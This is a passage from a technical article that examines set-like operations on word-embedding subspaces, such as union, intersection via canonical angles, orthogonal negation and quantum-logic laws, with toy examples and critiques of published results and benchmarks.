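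Widdows and colleagues illustrate when this behaviour is useful. If someone says that a town is 70 or 80 miles away, a listener will accept 74 miles as consistent with that. If buses leave at 9 or 11, nobody expects one at 10. The sum space suits the first kind of "or", since it fills in what lies between its inputs. It also extrapolates beyond them, as with "sunset", where two of the weights are negative. Filling in might be reasonable for "red or yellow", since orange lies between the two. For "fruit or furniture", the sum space also includes points halfway between the two, though it is hard to say what a word there would be.

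In the doctoral thesis *Semantic Operations on an Embedding Space*, Ishibashi (2023) tested the union on real embeddings. Ishibashi spanned Male with 49 words and Female with 44, drew random vectors from the sum space and looked up the nearest words that were in neither list. The top three were "moms", "uncle" and "granddads" with GloVe, and "siblings", "bachelors" and "giantess" with word2vec. All six are sensible, and "siblings", which is neither a male nor a female word, benefits because the sum also contains combinations of male and female vectors. But three results per embedding are little evidence of whether the sum includes too much, since unrelated words would show up further down the ranking. If the 93 words are linearly independent, the sum has 93 of the 300 dimensions, and a random vector from the full space typically scores 0.56 in it, compared with 0.40 in Male and 0.38 in Female.

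The problem grows as the union includes more categories. Thirty categories of ten dimensions each, with no directions in common, fill a 300-dimensional space, so every word in the vocabulary belongs to their union. The union of thirty short word lists would contain only a tiny part of the vocabulary. A program can avoid this problem by using a word's highest score for any one category as its score for the union, which leaves "sunset" at 0.71. However, in general no single subspace produces those scores, so the result can't be used in another subspace operation.

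### Canonical angles

The intersection needs no substitute because the vectors that lie in both A and B always form a subspace, though it may contain only the zero vector. A program can find it from the canonical angles between A and B, also called principal angles.

Björck and Golub (1973), in *Numerical Methods for Computing Angles Between Linear Subspaces*, define the canonical angles between subspaces A and B one at a time. The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between a unit vector u₁ in A and a unit vector v₁ in B. The second, θ₂, is the smallest angle between a unit vector u₂ in A orthogonal to u₁ and a unit vector v₂ in B orthogonal to v₁. The process continues, with each new vector orthogonal to all earlier ones from its subspace, until the smaller subspace has no directions left. Two planes therefore have two canonical angles, and a line and a plane have one. When A is the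 line through a word vector, the cosine of that single angle is the word's membership score in B.

Björck and Golub show that one matrix factorization yields all the angles together. Let M be the matrix of dot products between the basis vectors of A and those of B. Any unit vector u in A is a weighted sum of A's basis vectors, with a list of weights y of length 1. Likewise, any unit vector v in B has a list of weights z of length 1. Their dot product is then

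u · v = yᵀMz

The singular values of M are the successive maxima of this expression, under the same orthogonality conditions as in the definition of the angles. They are therefore the cosines of the canonical angles.

For Colour and Fruit, the matrix M is:

| | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Its singular values are 1 and 0.5, so the canonical angles are 0 and 60 degrees. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that the number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection. Colour and Fruit have one zero angle, so they share exactly one line.

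To find that line, take the weights that belong to the singular value 1, which are y = (0.58, 0.82), and apply them to the basis of Colour:

0.58 × (1, 0, 0, 0) + 0.82 × (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) = (0.58, 0.58, 0.58, 0)

This is the vector for "orange", scaled to length 1.

The intersection algorithm printed by Ishibashi and colleagues omits this last step and returns the weights, in this example a list of two numbers, although its stated output is a set of vectors in the embedding space. A reader who implements it as printed gets vectors of the wrong length, or meaningless ones if the lengths happen to match. Ishibashi's thesis and the released code both multiply the weights by the basis.

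### A small change to "orange"

So far, the vector for "orange" has been the same in Colour and Fruit. With contextual embeddings, it might differ. Suppose it is (1, 1, 1, 0.2) in Fruit and still (1, 1, 1, 0) in Colour. The cosine between the two is 0.993, so most programs would treat them as nearly identical.

The largest singular value of M falls from 1 to about 0.993, and the second remains about 0.5. The smallest angle between the subspaces is now 6.6 degrees, so their exact intersection is only the zero vector. This also follows from the coordinates, since every vector in Colour has 0 as its fourth coordinate, and the only vectors in the new Fruit with that property are multiples of "apple", which is not in Colour.

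The 0.2 difference in one coordinate that empties "colour and fruit" also expands "colour or fruit". The union's dimension is now 2 + 2 − 0 = 4, so it fills the whole toy space. "Chair" scored 0 in the union before and now scores 1, because its vector is five times the difference between the two versions of "orange".

### Why exact intersections are usually empty

In a typical 300-dimensional embedding, two category subspaces usually intersect only at the zero vector. For example, two lists of five words give ten vectors, which are almost always linearly independent. The sum of the two subspaces then has dimension 10, so by the dimension formula their intersection has dimension 5 + 5 − 10 = 0. The intersection is larger only if the lists share a word or their vectors satisfy some other exact linear equation, which practically never happens with learned coordinates.

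The formula also sets a minimum dimension for the intersection. The sum cannot have more than 300 dimensions, so two subspaces of 160 dimensions each must share at least 20, even if one comes from bird names and the other from legal terms. For unrelated word lists, the exact intersection contains only the zero vector until the dimensions of the two subspaces add up to more than 300, after which they must overlap.

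Two different planes through the origin of three-dimensional space always meet in a line, but in four or more dimensions they usually meet only at the origin. The original Colour and Fruit both lie in the three-dimensional space of vectors (a, b, c, 0), so they would have shared a line even without a word in common. For example, span(red, orange) and span(apple, sunset) have no words in common, but both contain (0, 1, 1, 0), which equals orange − red and apple + sunset.

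### The tolerance

Because exact overlap is rare, a program needs a threshold below which an angle counts as zero. Ishibashi and colleagues keep every direction whose cosine differs from 1 by at most a tolerance α. Their paper gives no value for α, but the released code defaults to 0.01, which accepts cosines above 0.99.

A cosine threshold of 0.99 allows angles up to about 8.1 degrees, because the cosine changes slowly near an angle of zero. In the modified toy example, the code would accept the cosine of 0.993 and return (0.57, 0.58, 0.58, 0), almost exactly the direction of "orange". If the fourth coordinate of Fruit's "orange" is 0.3 instead of 0.2, the largest cosine is 0.986 and the code returns an empty intersection.

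The appropriate tolerance depends on the purpose. The numerical software package Scilab has a general-purpose intersection routine, *spaninter*, whose default threshold is the square root of the machine precision, or about 0.000000015. This allows for little more than rounding errors. A tolerance of 0.01 is hundreds of thousands of times larger and allows for two categories pointing in similar but different directions, so choosing it is partly a judgement about meaning.

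A near-intersection also has no unique direction. The closest vectors in Colour and Fruit are 6.6 degrees apart, and the released code returns the one from the subspace with fewer dimensions. If the dimensions are equal, it returns the one from the first subspace the user names. The result for "colour and fruit" can therefore differ slightly from the result for "fruit and colour", whereas order never affects the intersection of sets.

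For very small angles, Björck and Golub recommend computing sines, because the cosine hardly changes near zero and rounding can make a small angle indistinguishable from zero. They subtract from each basis vector of B its projection onto A, then take the singular values of the matrix of remainders, which are the sines of the canonical angles. At 6.6 degrees, the cosine differs from 1 by only about 0.007, while the sine is 0.11.

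Their analysis also explains why near-synonyms make poor seed words for an intersection. The possible error in the angles grows with the *condition number* of each list, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of its matrix of word vectors. For two word vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.99, the condition number is about 14. A 1% error in those vectors could shift a canonical angle by up to roughly 11 degrees, more than the 8.1-degree tolerance. This happens because the small difference between the two vectors determines the second dimension of their span, so a small error can change that direction a lot.

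### Measuring overlap without a cut-off

Adding up the squared cosines of all the canonical angles avoids the yes-or-no decision. *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2025) uses this sum to measure similarity between subspaces. For the original Colour and Fruit, the sum is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. Changing the fourth coordinate of "orange" to 0.2 lowers it only to 1.24, and a value of 0.3 gives 1.22. Dividing the sum by the dimension of one subspace gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much of that subspace lies inside the other. Like the membership score, the sum needs a baseline. For two random subspaces of dimensions k and l in d dimensions, its expected value is kl/d, which is already 1 for two planes in the toy space but only about 0.08 for two 5-dimensional subspaces of a 300-dimensional embedding.

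To combine concepts, Moreira and colleagues represent each subspace by its *projector*, the matrix that sends every vector to its projection onto that subspace. Multiplying two projectors gives a matrix that projects onto one subspace and then onto the other. This product is the projector of the intersection only if the order of the projections makes no difference, which requires every canonical angle to be 0 or 90 degrees. Colour and Fruit also have an angle of 60 degrees, so projecting once onto each is not enough. Starting from "apple", projecting onto Fruit and then Colour gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), and repeating both projections gives (0.25, 0.38, 0.38, 0). Further repetitions approach (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0), the projection of "apple" onto the line through "orange".

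With the modified "orange", the same procedure converges slowly to zero. Each round keeps 98.7% of the length along the closest pair of directions. About 88% remains after ten rounds and about half after fifty, so the number of rounds acts as another tolerance.

Moreira and colleagues note that the exact intersection of semantically unrelated concepts contains only the zero vector. In practice they use the product of two softened projectors, which shrink weak directions instead of either keeping or deleting them. They tested this on sentences by combining, for each of 150 descriptions, a statement that follows from the description with either another such statement or one that contradicts the description. In 95% to 97% of comparisons, the product method scored a combination that follows from its description higher than one that does not. Averaging ordinary sentence vectors did so in 83% to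 91%. However, they had trained their subspaces on judgements about which sentences follow from which. Their result shows that a soft overlap can work when training shapes the subspaces for that purpose, which is not the case for the span of a few pretrained word vectors.

### What a shared direction can mean

If two lists contain the same word, that word's vector lies in both subspaces and produces a zero angle, but a program could have found the word by comparing the lists. An intersection is more informative when it recovers a word on neither list.

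Ishibashi's thesis reports one such case, in which the Colour and Fruit subspaces were each spanned by ten words and "orange" was left out of both lists. The three words nearest to the intersection were "orange", "peach" and "kumquat" with GloVe, and "pear_apple", "pear" and "orange" with word2vec. For comparison, the nearest neighbours of the listed words were "magenta", "black" and "colors" with GloVe, and "black", "surged" and "climbed" with word2vec. The subspace method found the intended word both times, and "peach" also names a colour, but the other results are mainly fruit. The test covers only one pair of categories. Two 10-dimensional subspaces without a shared seed word would almost certainly have no exact intersection, so the overlap must have come from the tolerance or from other words that appeared in both lists.

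Two subspaces can also share an attribute without sharing any members. The four-coordinate example from the previous section, with coordinates for human, gender, royal and family, shows how:

| Category | Members | Difference between the members |
|---|---|---|
| Male | man (1, 0.5, 0, 0), king (1, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Female | woman (1, −0.5, 0, 0), queen (1, −0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

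The cosines of the canonical angles are 1 and 0.6, so the subspaces share exactly one line, which represents royalty. The sets "male" and "female" have no members in common here, but their subspaces intersect in a property that varies within both. "King" and "queen" each score 0.67 in "male and female", while "man" and "woman" score 0. Reading these scores as membership would wrongly imply that a king or a queen is both male and female.

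Finally, the shared direction may be one that nearly all vectors have in common. The usage example that Ishibashi and colleagues publish with their code happens to show this. It generates one list of 50 vectors and another of 80, and each vector has 300 random coordinates between 0 and 1. The 130 vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, so the exact intersection is almost certainly empty, yet the code returns one shared direction. This happens because the coordinates are all positive, with an average of 0.5. The average of each list is therefore close to (0.5, 0.5, …, 0.5), and the two averages have an expected cosine of about 0.995, which is within the tolerance. For the same reason, another random vector scores 0.89 in the subspace of the 50 vectors, although the chance level for 50 dimensions is 0.41.

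Real word vectors have a weaker common component. With the GloVe lengths that Mu and Viswanath measured, the averages of two lists whose words share only the mean vector would have a cosine of about 0.46 for five-word lists and about 0.89 for fifty-word lists. Both are below 0.99, but a researcher who loosened the tolerance or read the cosines directly would see substantial overlap. Subtracting the vocabulary mean first, as Mu and Viswanath recommend, removes this component. The same angles are then worth computing for pairs of unrelated lists of the same size, because even two random 5-dimensional subspaces of a 300-dimensional space have a largest cosine of roughly 0.2.

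## Complement as the orthogonal subspace, and which laws of set algebra hold

The complement of a set contains everything outside the set, but the vectors outside a subspace don't form a subspace. For example, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) both lie outside Colour, but their sum is the vector for "red". Quantum logic therefore replaces the complement of a subspace A with its *orthogonal complement*, written A⊥, which contains every vector at right angles to every vector in A.

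A vector is orthogonal to every vector in Colour if it is orthogonal to Colour's basis vectors. A vector (w, x, y, z) is orthogonal to (1, 0, 0, 0) exactly when w = 0, and to (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) exactly when x + y = 0. Not-Colour therefore consists of all vectors of the form (0, b, −b, c). In a d-dimensional embedding space, the complement of a k-dimensional subspace has d − k dimensions.

The definition in Ishibashi and colleagues' paper uses the symbol for "there exists" where it needs "for all". Read literally, it admits any vector orthogonal to at least one vector in A. That includes every vector, because A contains the zero vector. Even if the zero vector were excluded, "red" would still count as a non-colour, because it is orthogonal to (0, 1, 1, 0), which lies in Colour.

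### How much "not A" rules out

When a program projects a vector v onto A, the remainder is the projection of v onto A⊥, so by Pythagoras

score(v, A)² + score(v, A⊥)² = 1

A program can therefore score a word against "not A" without computing a basis for the complement.

| Word | Colour | Not-Colour |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| orange | 1 | 0 |
| apple | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| sunset | 0.71 | 0.71 |
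| chair | 0 | 1 |

"Apple" belongs equally to Colour and not-Colour. The squared scores, 0.5 and 0.5, are easier to interpret than the scores themselves because they add up to 1, as probabilities do. Quantum mechanics treats the squared length of a projection as the probability of the corresponding measurement result.

In a 300-dimensional embedding, the complement of a category built from five words has 295 dimensions, so a random vector typically scores √(295/300) = 0.99 in it. Even clear members of a category can score well on its negation. "Beethoven" scored 0.84 in Lee's composer subspace, so it scores 0.54 on "not a composer". A word at Lee's acceptance threshold of 0.6 scores 0.8 on the negation.

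The subspace "not A" is large, but so is the complement of a five-word set, which contains nearly the whole vocabulary. A set's complement completely excludes every member of the set, while the subspace version completely excludes only the vectors that lie exactly in A. Ranking words by "not A" adds no information, because it reverses the ranking by A. The complement is useful only in combination with something else, as in "fruit but not colour".

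For sets, that combination is an intersection with the complement. In the toy space, though, Fruit and not-Colour share only the zero vector. Vectors in not-Colour have 0 as their first coordinate and opposite numbers as their second and third. Vectors in Fruit have equal first and third coordinates, so a vector in both must have 0 for every coordinate. "Apple" is therefore not in "fruit and not colour", even though it is on the fruit list and not on the colour list.

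### Removing a meaning from a query

Widdows avoided the empty intersection by projecting instead of intersecting. To compute "a NOT b" for two word vectors, a program removes from a the part that lies along b:

a NOT b = a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

The result is the projection of a onto the orthogonal complement of b, so its cosine with b is 0. For "orange NOT red", the dot product is 1 and "red" has length 1, so the result is (1, 1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (0, 1, 1, 0). Its cosine with "apple" is 0.71, up from 0.58 for "orange" alone, and its cosine with "red" falls from 0.58 to 0.

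The documentation of Infomap, a word-vector package that includes this operation, gives the formula as a − (a · b)b, which is correct only if b has length 1. For "red NOT orange" with the toy vectors, this gives (0, −1, −1, 0), whose dot product with "orange" is −2 instead of 0. Dividing the subtracted term by ‖b‖² = 3 gives the correct result, (0.67, −0.33, −0.33, 0).

Widdows and colleagues explain the operation with the word "suit", whose vector is roughly the sum of a lawsuit part and a garment part. A user who wants clothing can search for "suit NOT lawsuit", which removes the lawsuit part and leaves most of the garment part.

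The operation also affects words that the user didn't mention. If a and b have length 1, the dot product of any other word w with the new query is

(a NOT b) · w = a · w − (a · b)(b · w)

So w loses similarity to the query in proportion to its similarity to b. In "red NOT orange", the cosine of "apple" with the query falls from 0 to −0.41, because "apple" resembles "orange". This helps if the user wants to avoid the whole subject of b, but hurts if b shares something with a that the user wants to keep. If a and b are already orthogonal, nothing changes.

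Removing several unwanted words one at a time doesn't work in general. Removing "orange" from "apple" gives (−0.33, 0.67, −0.33, 0), and then removing "red" gives (0, 0.67, −0.33, 0), which again has a positive dot product with "orange". The program has to remove the projection onto the span of all the unwanted words. For "apple NOT (red OR orange)", that leaves (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0), which is orthogonal to both. Applying the same projection to a language model's hidden states is a way to delete a concept from the model's computation.

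### Tests in document retrieval

Widdows tested vector negation in 2003 on queries such as "web NOT internet". The usual Boolean method retrieves documents for "web" and discards any that contain the string "internet", so it keeps a page about browsers and servers that doesn't use that word. With vector negation, synonyms and neighbours of the negated term occurred up to 76% less often in the retrieved documents than with the Boolean method.

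The formula for (a NOT b) · w predicts an effect in this direction, and the experiment shows that the effect extends from word vectors to whole documents and can be large. However, 76% is the largest reduction, not a typical one, and it measures unwanted words rather than whether users wanted the documents. Only the Boolean filter guarantees that no retrieved document contains the negated word. A document that mentions "internet" once can still have a high cosine with "web NOT internet" if the rest of it is about spiders.

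In *Orthogonal negation for document re-ranking*, Basile, Caputo and Semeraro measured relevance directly, using a standard test collection in which judges had marked the relevant documents for each query. A conventional search engine first retrieved 1,000 documents. The program then summed the vectors of some documents it treated as relevant and made this sum orthogonal to the sum of some non-relevant ones. It re-ranked the 1,000 documents by a weighted average of each one's original score and its cosine with the resulting vector.

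They also compared this with an older method that subtracts the whole average non-relevant vector. The two methods differ when there is little to remove. "Chair" has no component along "red", so "chair NOT red" is still "chair". But chair − red = (−1, 0, 0, 1) has a cosine of −0.71 with "red", so plain subtraction would needlessly push red things down the ranking.

The table gives the best mean average precision for each setting. This measure is 1 when every relevant document comes before every non-relevant one. The original ranking scored 0.414.

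| Non-relevant documents | Plain subtraction | Orthogonal negation |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.421 | 0.437 |
| taken from the bottom of the ranking | 0.418 | 0.438 |
| 40 that the judges had marked as non-relevant | 0.593 | 0.665 |

Assuming that the lowest-ranked documents were non-relevant barely improved the score, probably because those documents are so far from the query that there is little to remove. Using the 40 highest-ranked documents judged non-relevant raised the score by 61% over the original ranking. (Widdows and colleagues quote this gain as 66.46%, but 0.6646 is one of the precision scores.) Some of the gain may come from pushing down those same 40 documents, and Basile and colleagues concede that no real user would mark so many. With one document marked non-relevant and five assumed to be relevant, the best score was 0.461, an increase of 11%.

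The two methods' scores differed by 0.016 even with no non-relevant documents, so something other than negation separates them. But the gap was 0.072 with 40 judged documents, so most of the advantage seems to come from the orthogonal projection.

Basile and colleagues' method negates only the sum of the non-relevant documents' vectors, which is a single vector, although they describe it as negating a disjunction of all those documents. If two non-relevant documents have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (1, −1) is orthogonal to their sum but still has a cosine of 0.71 with the first document. Basile and colleagues' figures therefore don't measure how well negation works when it uses the orthogonal complement of a subspace with many dimensions.

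### What people mean by "not"

People use NOT in a search to avoid a subject, but "not" usually has a different function in conversation. *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2017) compares "This is not a dog, it is a wolf" with "This is not a dog, it is a screwdriver". Both are logically fine, but people are only likely to say the first. Denying that something is a dog suggests that it might have been one, so the listener expects a similar animal.

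Kruszewski and colleagues paired common nouns with possible alternatives and asked people to rate how plausible each resulting sentence was. Ordinary similarity between the two nouns' vectors predicted the ratings almost as well as the team estimated was possible. The orthogonal complement must therefore predict them badly, since ranking words by "not dog" reverses the ranking by similarity to "dog" and puts "screwdriver" far above "wolf".

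They also object to Widdows's version, in which a second word supplies the context. Someone who is "Italian but not Roman" still speaks Italian and shares many other properties with Romans, but making the vector orthogonal to "Roman" removes those properties too. The coordinates used earlier for human, gender, royal and family show the problem. "King" is (1, 0.5, 1, 0) and "man" is (1, 0.5, 0, 0), so "king NOT man" is (0, 0, 1, 0). A royal person who is not a man should be a queen, but this vector's human coordinate is 0, and its cosine is 0.67 with both "king" and "queen".

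Aina, Bernardi and Fernández, in *A distributional study of negated adjectives and antonyms*, looked at how people use negated adjectives. They replaced each occurrence of a phrase such as "not cold" with a single token, then trained word2vec on 2.7 billion tokens of text to get a vector for each phrase. From the phrase's cosine with the antonym ("hot"), they subtracted its cosine with the adjective ("cold"). A positive difference would mean that "not cold" is closer to "hot" than to "cold".

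| Type of antonym | Example | Number of cases | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate word | cold, hot | 198 | −0.19 |
| formed with a prefix | happy, unhappy | 185 | −0.04 |

So "not cold" is closer to "cold" than to "hot". The result was the same, at −0.19, for the 28 cases built from antonyms that the annotators agreed have no middle ground, such as "dead" and "alive". The nearest adjectives to "not dead" were, in order, "dead", "half-dead" and "alive". Double negation didn't cancel out either, since "not unhappy" was closer to "unhappy" than to "happy".

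These vectors record where people use a phrase, and people may say "not dead" instead of "alive" to contradict an expectation or to be polite. Aina and colleagues therefore warn against reading the distances directly as differences in meaning. Even so, the vector for "not cold" is close to the vector for "cold", whereas every vector in the orthogonal complement of "cold" has a cosine of 0 with the vector for "cold".

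### Adding context to negation

As one remedy, Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, propose splitting a word's vector into a *domain*, such as colour, and a *value* within it, and negating only the value, so "not blue" is still a colour. In the example with "man", treating gender as the value and reversing its sign gives (1, −0.5, 0, 0), the vector for "woman". But someone has to decide which coordinates belong to the domain and which to the value, and Kruszewski and colleagues see no way to learn this division from text on a large scale.

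*Towards Logical Negation in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (Lewis, 2020) also bases negation on orthogonality, but represents each word by a matrix. The matrix for "mammal" is the sum of the projectors of its subordinate terms in WordNet, such as "dog" and "whale", scaled so that the largest weight in any direction is 1. The matrix for "not mammal" is the identity matrix minus the "mammal" matrix. If the "mammal" matrix is the projector onto a subspace, the "not mammal" matrix is the projector onto the orthogonal complement. Otherwise, the "not mammal" matrix reduces a vector's component in each direction in proportion to that direction's weight in the "mammal" matrix. Conceptors, which are also soft projection matrices, use the same formula for NOT.

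This negation reverses entailment, as it should, since if every dog is a mammal, then every non-mammal is a non-dog. Lewis tested it on pairs of two-word sentences, where "dogs run" entails "mammals move" and "non-mammals run" entails "non-dogs move". The score was the probability of ranking an entailing pair above a non-entailing one. The best method of combining the noun and the verb scored 0.96 without negation, 0.87 with the noun negated, 0.93 with the verb negated and 0.95 with both negated. Using the noun alone scored 0.92 or 0.93 in all four cases. Under this entailment measure, "not B entails not A" automatically gets the same value as "A entails B", so the test is more informative about combining words than about negation.

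Lewis's operator is purely logical, and it would rank the screwdriver above the wolf. Rodatz, Shaikh and Yeh (2021) add context in *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics*. They combine the logical negation with a weighted sum of the broader terms above the word in WordNet, giving closer terms more weight. In their example, the only words are "apple", "orange", "fig" and "movie", all at right angles to each other. The logical negation of "apple" contains the other three equally. The context, "fruit", is ½ apple + ⅓ orange + ⅙ fig. Multiplying the weights leaves ⅓ orange + ⅙ fig, so "movie" drops out and "orange" is twice as likely as "fig".

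The logical negation alone correlated negatively with the human ratings from Kruszewski and colleagues. Adding context raised the correlation to 0.635. That figure is the best of many combinations of formulas compared on the same ratings, and much of it may come from the context, which gives higher scores to similar words with or without a negation. Rodatz and colleagues acknowledge that plain similarity already predicts the ratings well. They contribute a representation of "not an apple" that a program can use in further operations. *Composing Conversational Negation* (Shaikh, Yeh and colleagues, 2021) extends the method from single words to phrases and sentences.

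A query like "suit NOT lawsuit" already contains some of this context, because "suit" restricts the results to things related to suits. This helps explain why orthogonal negation can be useful in a search engine but a poor model of "This is not a dog".

### Laws that hold for subspaces

When a program chains operations, it matters which expressions are equivalent. Ishibashi and colleagues list De Morgan's laws, idempotence and double complement among the laws that hold in quantum logic. In *Quantum logic as motivated by quantum computing*, Dunn, Hagge and colleagues add non-contradiction and show where the distributive law fails.

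| Law | Does it hold for subspaces? |
|---|---|
| Idempotence: "A and A" and "A or A" both equal A | yes |
| Double complement: "not not A" equals A | yes |
| De Morgan: "not (A or B)" equals "not A and not B", and "not (A and B)" equals "not A or not B" | yes |
| Non-contradiction: "A and not A" is empty | yes, apart from the zero vector |
| Excluded middle: "A or not A" is everything | yes, but a word can lie in neither |
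| Distributive law: "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)" | no |

De Morgan's laws are easy to check in the toy space. Colour + Fruit consists of all vectors (a, b, c, 0), so its complement is the line through "chair". Not-Colour consists of the vectors (0, b, −b, c), and not-Fruit consists of the vectors (a, 0, −a, c). The only vectors in both are (0, 0, 0, c), which form the same line.

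The law of excluded middle holds in a weaker sense for subspaces than for sets. Colour and not-Colour together span the whole space, but "apple" lies in neither. Its vector is the sum of one vector from each, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0).

A set also has only one complement, while many subspaces share only the zero vector with Colour and together with it span the whole space. One of them is span(apple, chair), which is arguably a more natural "not colour" than the orthogonal complement, since it contains two of the non-colour words exactly. *Compatible Quantum Theory* (2014) notes that the orthogonal complement is the only one at right angles to the original subspace. The definition of "not" therefore depends on angles, which a language model's predictions don't determine for its unembedding vectors.

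### Where the distributive law fails

Let Sunset be the line through the vector for "sunset", (0, 0, 1, 0). For sets, "sunset and (colour or fruit)" must equal "(sunset and colour) or (sunset and fruit)". For subspaces, the two sides come out differently:

- Colour + Fruit contains every vector (a, b, c, 0), so Sunset ∩ (Colour + Fruit) is the whole Sunset line.
- "Sunset" lies in neither Colour nor Fruit, so Sunset ∩ Colour and Sunset ∩ Fruit each contain only the zero vector, and so does their sum.

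The law fails because a union can contain vectors that are in neither of its parts. The simplest example is any three different lines through the origin of a plane, where the union of two lines is the whole plane and so contains the third. A program that rewrites a query into a form equivalent for sets can therefore get a different answer.

The empty result for "fruit and not colour" is another example. A set always splits into the part inside another set and the part outside it, so the fruits are the fruits that are colours plus the fruits that aren't. With subspaces, however, Fruit ∩ Colour is the line through "orange" and Fruit ∩ not-Colour is only the zero vector. Combining them gives just the "orange" line, which leaves out "apple".

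According to *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014), the failure also leaves quantum logic without the ordinary "if". In classical logic, "if A then B" means "not A or B". In the toy space, not-Fruit + Colour has four dimensions, so "if it is a fruit, it is a colour" holds for every vector, including "apple". Widdows and colleagues describe a replacement by the computer scientist C. J. van Rijsbergen, A⊥ + (A ∩ B), which means "not A, or both A and B". For Fruit and Colour, this is a three-dimensional space in which "orange" and "chair" score 1 and "apple" scores only 0.58. It also allows a valid inference, because

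A ∩ (A⊥ + (A ∩ B)) = A ∩ B

so a vector that lies in A and satisfies "if A then B" must lie in B. Dunn and colleagues call this equation the orthomodular law, a weakened form of the distributive law that holds for all subspaces.

A stronger law also holds in finite-dimensional spaces, which include all word embeddings. If B lies entirely inside A, then A ∩ (B + C) = B + (A ∩ C), as for sets. A program can therefore expand "fruit and (citrus or colour)" to "citrus or (fruit and colour)" if the citrus subspace lies exactly inside the fruit subspace. This is the case if every word on the citrus list is also on the fruit list and neither subspace has been truncated.

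### When ordinary set algebra returns

Suppose every category subspace is spanned by a subset of one shared orthonormal basis. The sum of two subspaces is then spanned by the union of their subsets, their intersection by the intersection of the subsets, and the orthogonal complement of a subspace by the basis vectors outside its subset. Every law of set algebra therefore holds for these subspaces, including the distributive law.

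We can test for this without finding the basis. *Relativistic Quantum Dynamics* explains that physicists call two subspaces *compatible* if projecting onto one and then the other gives the same result in either order. If every pair of subspaces in a collection is compatible, they all share an orthonormal basis. Colour and Fruit fail the test because the angle between them is 60 degrees.

The most direct way to pass it would be to give each word its own dimension. With five dimensions for the five toy words, "apple" scores 0 in Colour, "sunset" scores 0 in "colour or fruit", and "fruit and not colour" is the line through "apple". But every pair of words is then orthogonal, so the embedding loses the similarities that made it useful, and "cat" is again no closer to "dog" than to "Tuesday". The soft scores become yes-or-no membership again. A vocabulary of a million words would also need a million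 dimensions.

A less drastic option is to use basis vectors for attributes, such as royalty or gender, and represent words as combinations of them. Categories spanned by sets of these basis vectors obey set algebra, while individual words still have graded scores. However, a 300-dimensional embedding can hold at most 300 mutually orthogonal attributes, and neither word2vec nor GloVe training requires the directions of meaningful attributes to be orthogonal.

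A researcher can make word vectors orthogonal by changing the coordinates. A suitable linear map turns any 300 linearly independent vectors in a 300-dimensional space into an orthonormal basis. In the toy space, "red", "orange", "apple" and "chair" are linearly independent, so a new dot product can make them orthonormal. Colour and Fruit then become compatible, "apple" scores 0 in Colour, and "fruit and not colour" is the line through "apple", as it should be.

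However, "sunset" equals orange − red − apple, so in the new basis it scores 0.82 in each category, up from 0.71, and still scores 1 in their union. The distributive law holds for the subspaces built from the four chosen words, but it still fails for the line through "sunset".

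## Tests on finding words and comparing sentences

Ishibashi and colleagues tested their subspace operations on two tasks: extending a list of words from a few examples, and judging how similar two sentences are. They used embeddings that are now old, mainly word2vec, GloVe, BERT and SimCSE (a 2021 version of BERT trained further to compare sentences).

### Extending a list of words

The word task comes from *Deep Sets* (2017). A program receives a few words, such as "tiger", "lion" and "cheetah", and must find others that belong with them, such as "jaguar" and "puma". Ishibashi and colleagues used the smallest of the three datasets, with a vocabulary of 17,000 words and 100 test lists of 50 words each. For each list, they built a subspace from five fixed words and ranked the vocabulary by soft membership score. Recall at 100 is the percentage of the list's other 45 words that rank in the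 top 100.

They also made 100 unions and 100 intersections from randomly chosen pairs of lists. They limited each union to 50 words and required each intersection to have at least ten words.

They compared the subspaces with two other methods that need no training. The nearest-neighbour method ranks words by their cosine similarity to the given words. The fuzzy-set method, from *Don't Settle for Average, Go for the Max* (2019), represents a list of words by a single vector that takes the largest value in each coordinate across the words' vectors.

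In the toy space, "red" is (1, 0, 0, 0) and "orange" is (1, 1, 1, 0), so the fuzzy-set vector for Colour is (1, 1, 1, 0). "Apple" and "orange" give the same vector for Fruit, so the method can't distinguish the two categories. The method also had no membership score for single words, so Ishibashi and colleagues used the cosine between the word's vector and the list's vector. "Red" scores 0.58 for Colour, no higher than "apple" or "sunset".

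The table gives recall at 100, followed by the median rank of the missing words in brackets. A lower rank is better.

| Method | Embedding | Single lists | Unions | Intersections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | none | 0.6 (8,520) | 0.6 (8,422) | 0.2 (7,929) |
| Nearest neighbour | word2vec | 28.1 (641) | 17.5 (3,270) | 23.5 (3,304) |
| Fuzzy set | word2vec | 19.9 (1,240) | 2.8 (4,426) | 4.7 (3,420) |
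| Subspace | word2vec | 29.7 (478) | 18.4 (1,202) | 25.7 (1,445) |
| Fuzzy set | GloVe | 30.9 (320) | 5.4 (2,347) | 32.5 (255) |
| Subspace | GloVe | 35.7 (246) | 24.4 (407) | 44.2 (149) |

The subspace beats the fuzzy set in every comparison, and by a wide margin on unions. But with word2vec, the fuzzy set also does far worse than the nearest-neighbour method, which is therefore the stronger baseline. On single lists, the subspace's recall is 1.6 points higher than the nearest-neighbour method's, or less than one extra word per list.

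The subspace does best with GloVe, but there is no nearest-neighbour result for GloVe, so the published figures don't show which of the two methods is better with it. Switching from word2vec to GloVe raises recall on single lists by 6 points for the subspace and 11 for the fuzzy set. If the nearest-neighbour method gained 6 points, its recall would be 34.1, just below the subspace's. If it gained 11, its recall would be 39.1, well above the subspace's.

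### Early and late in the ranking

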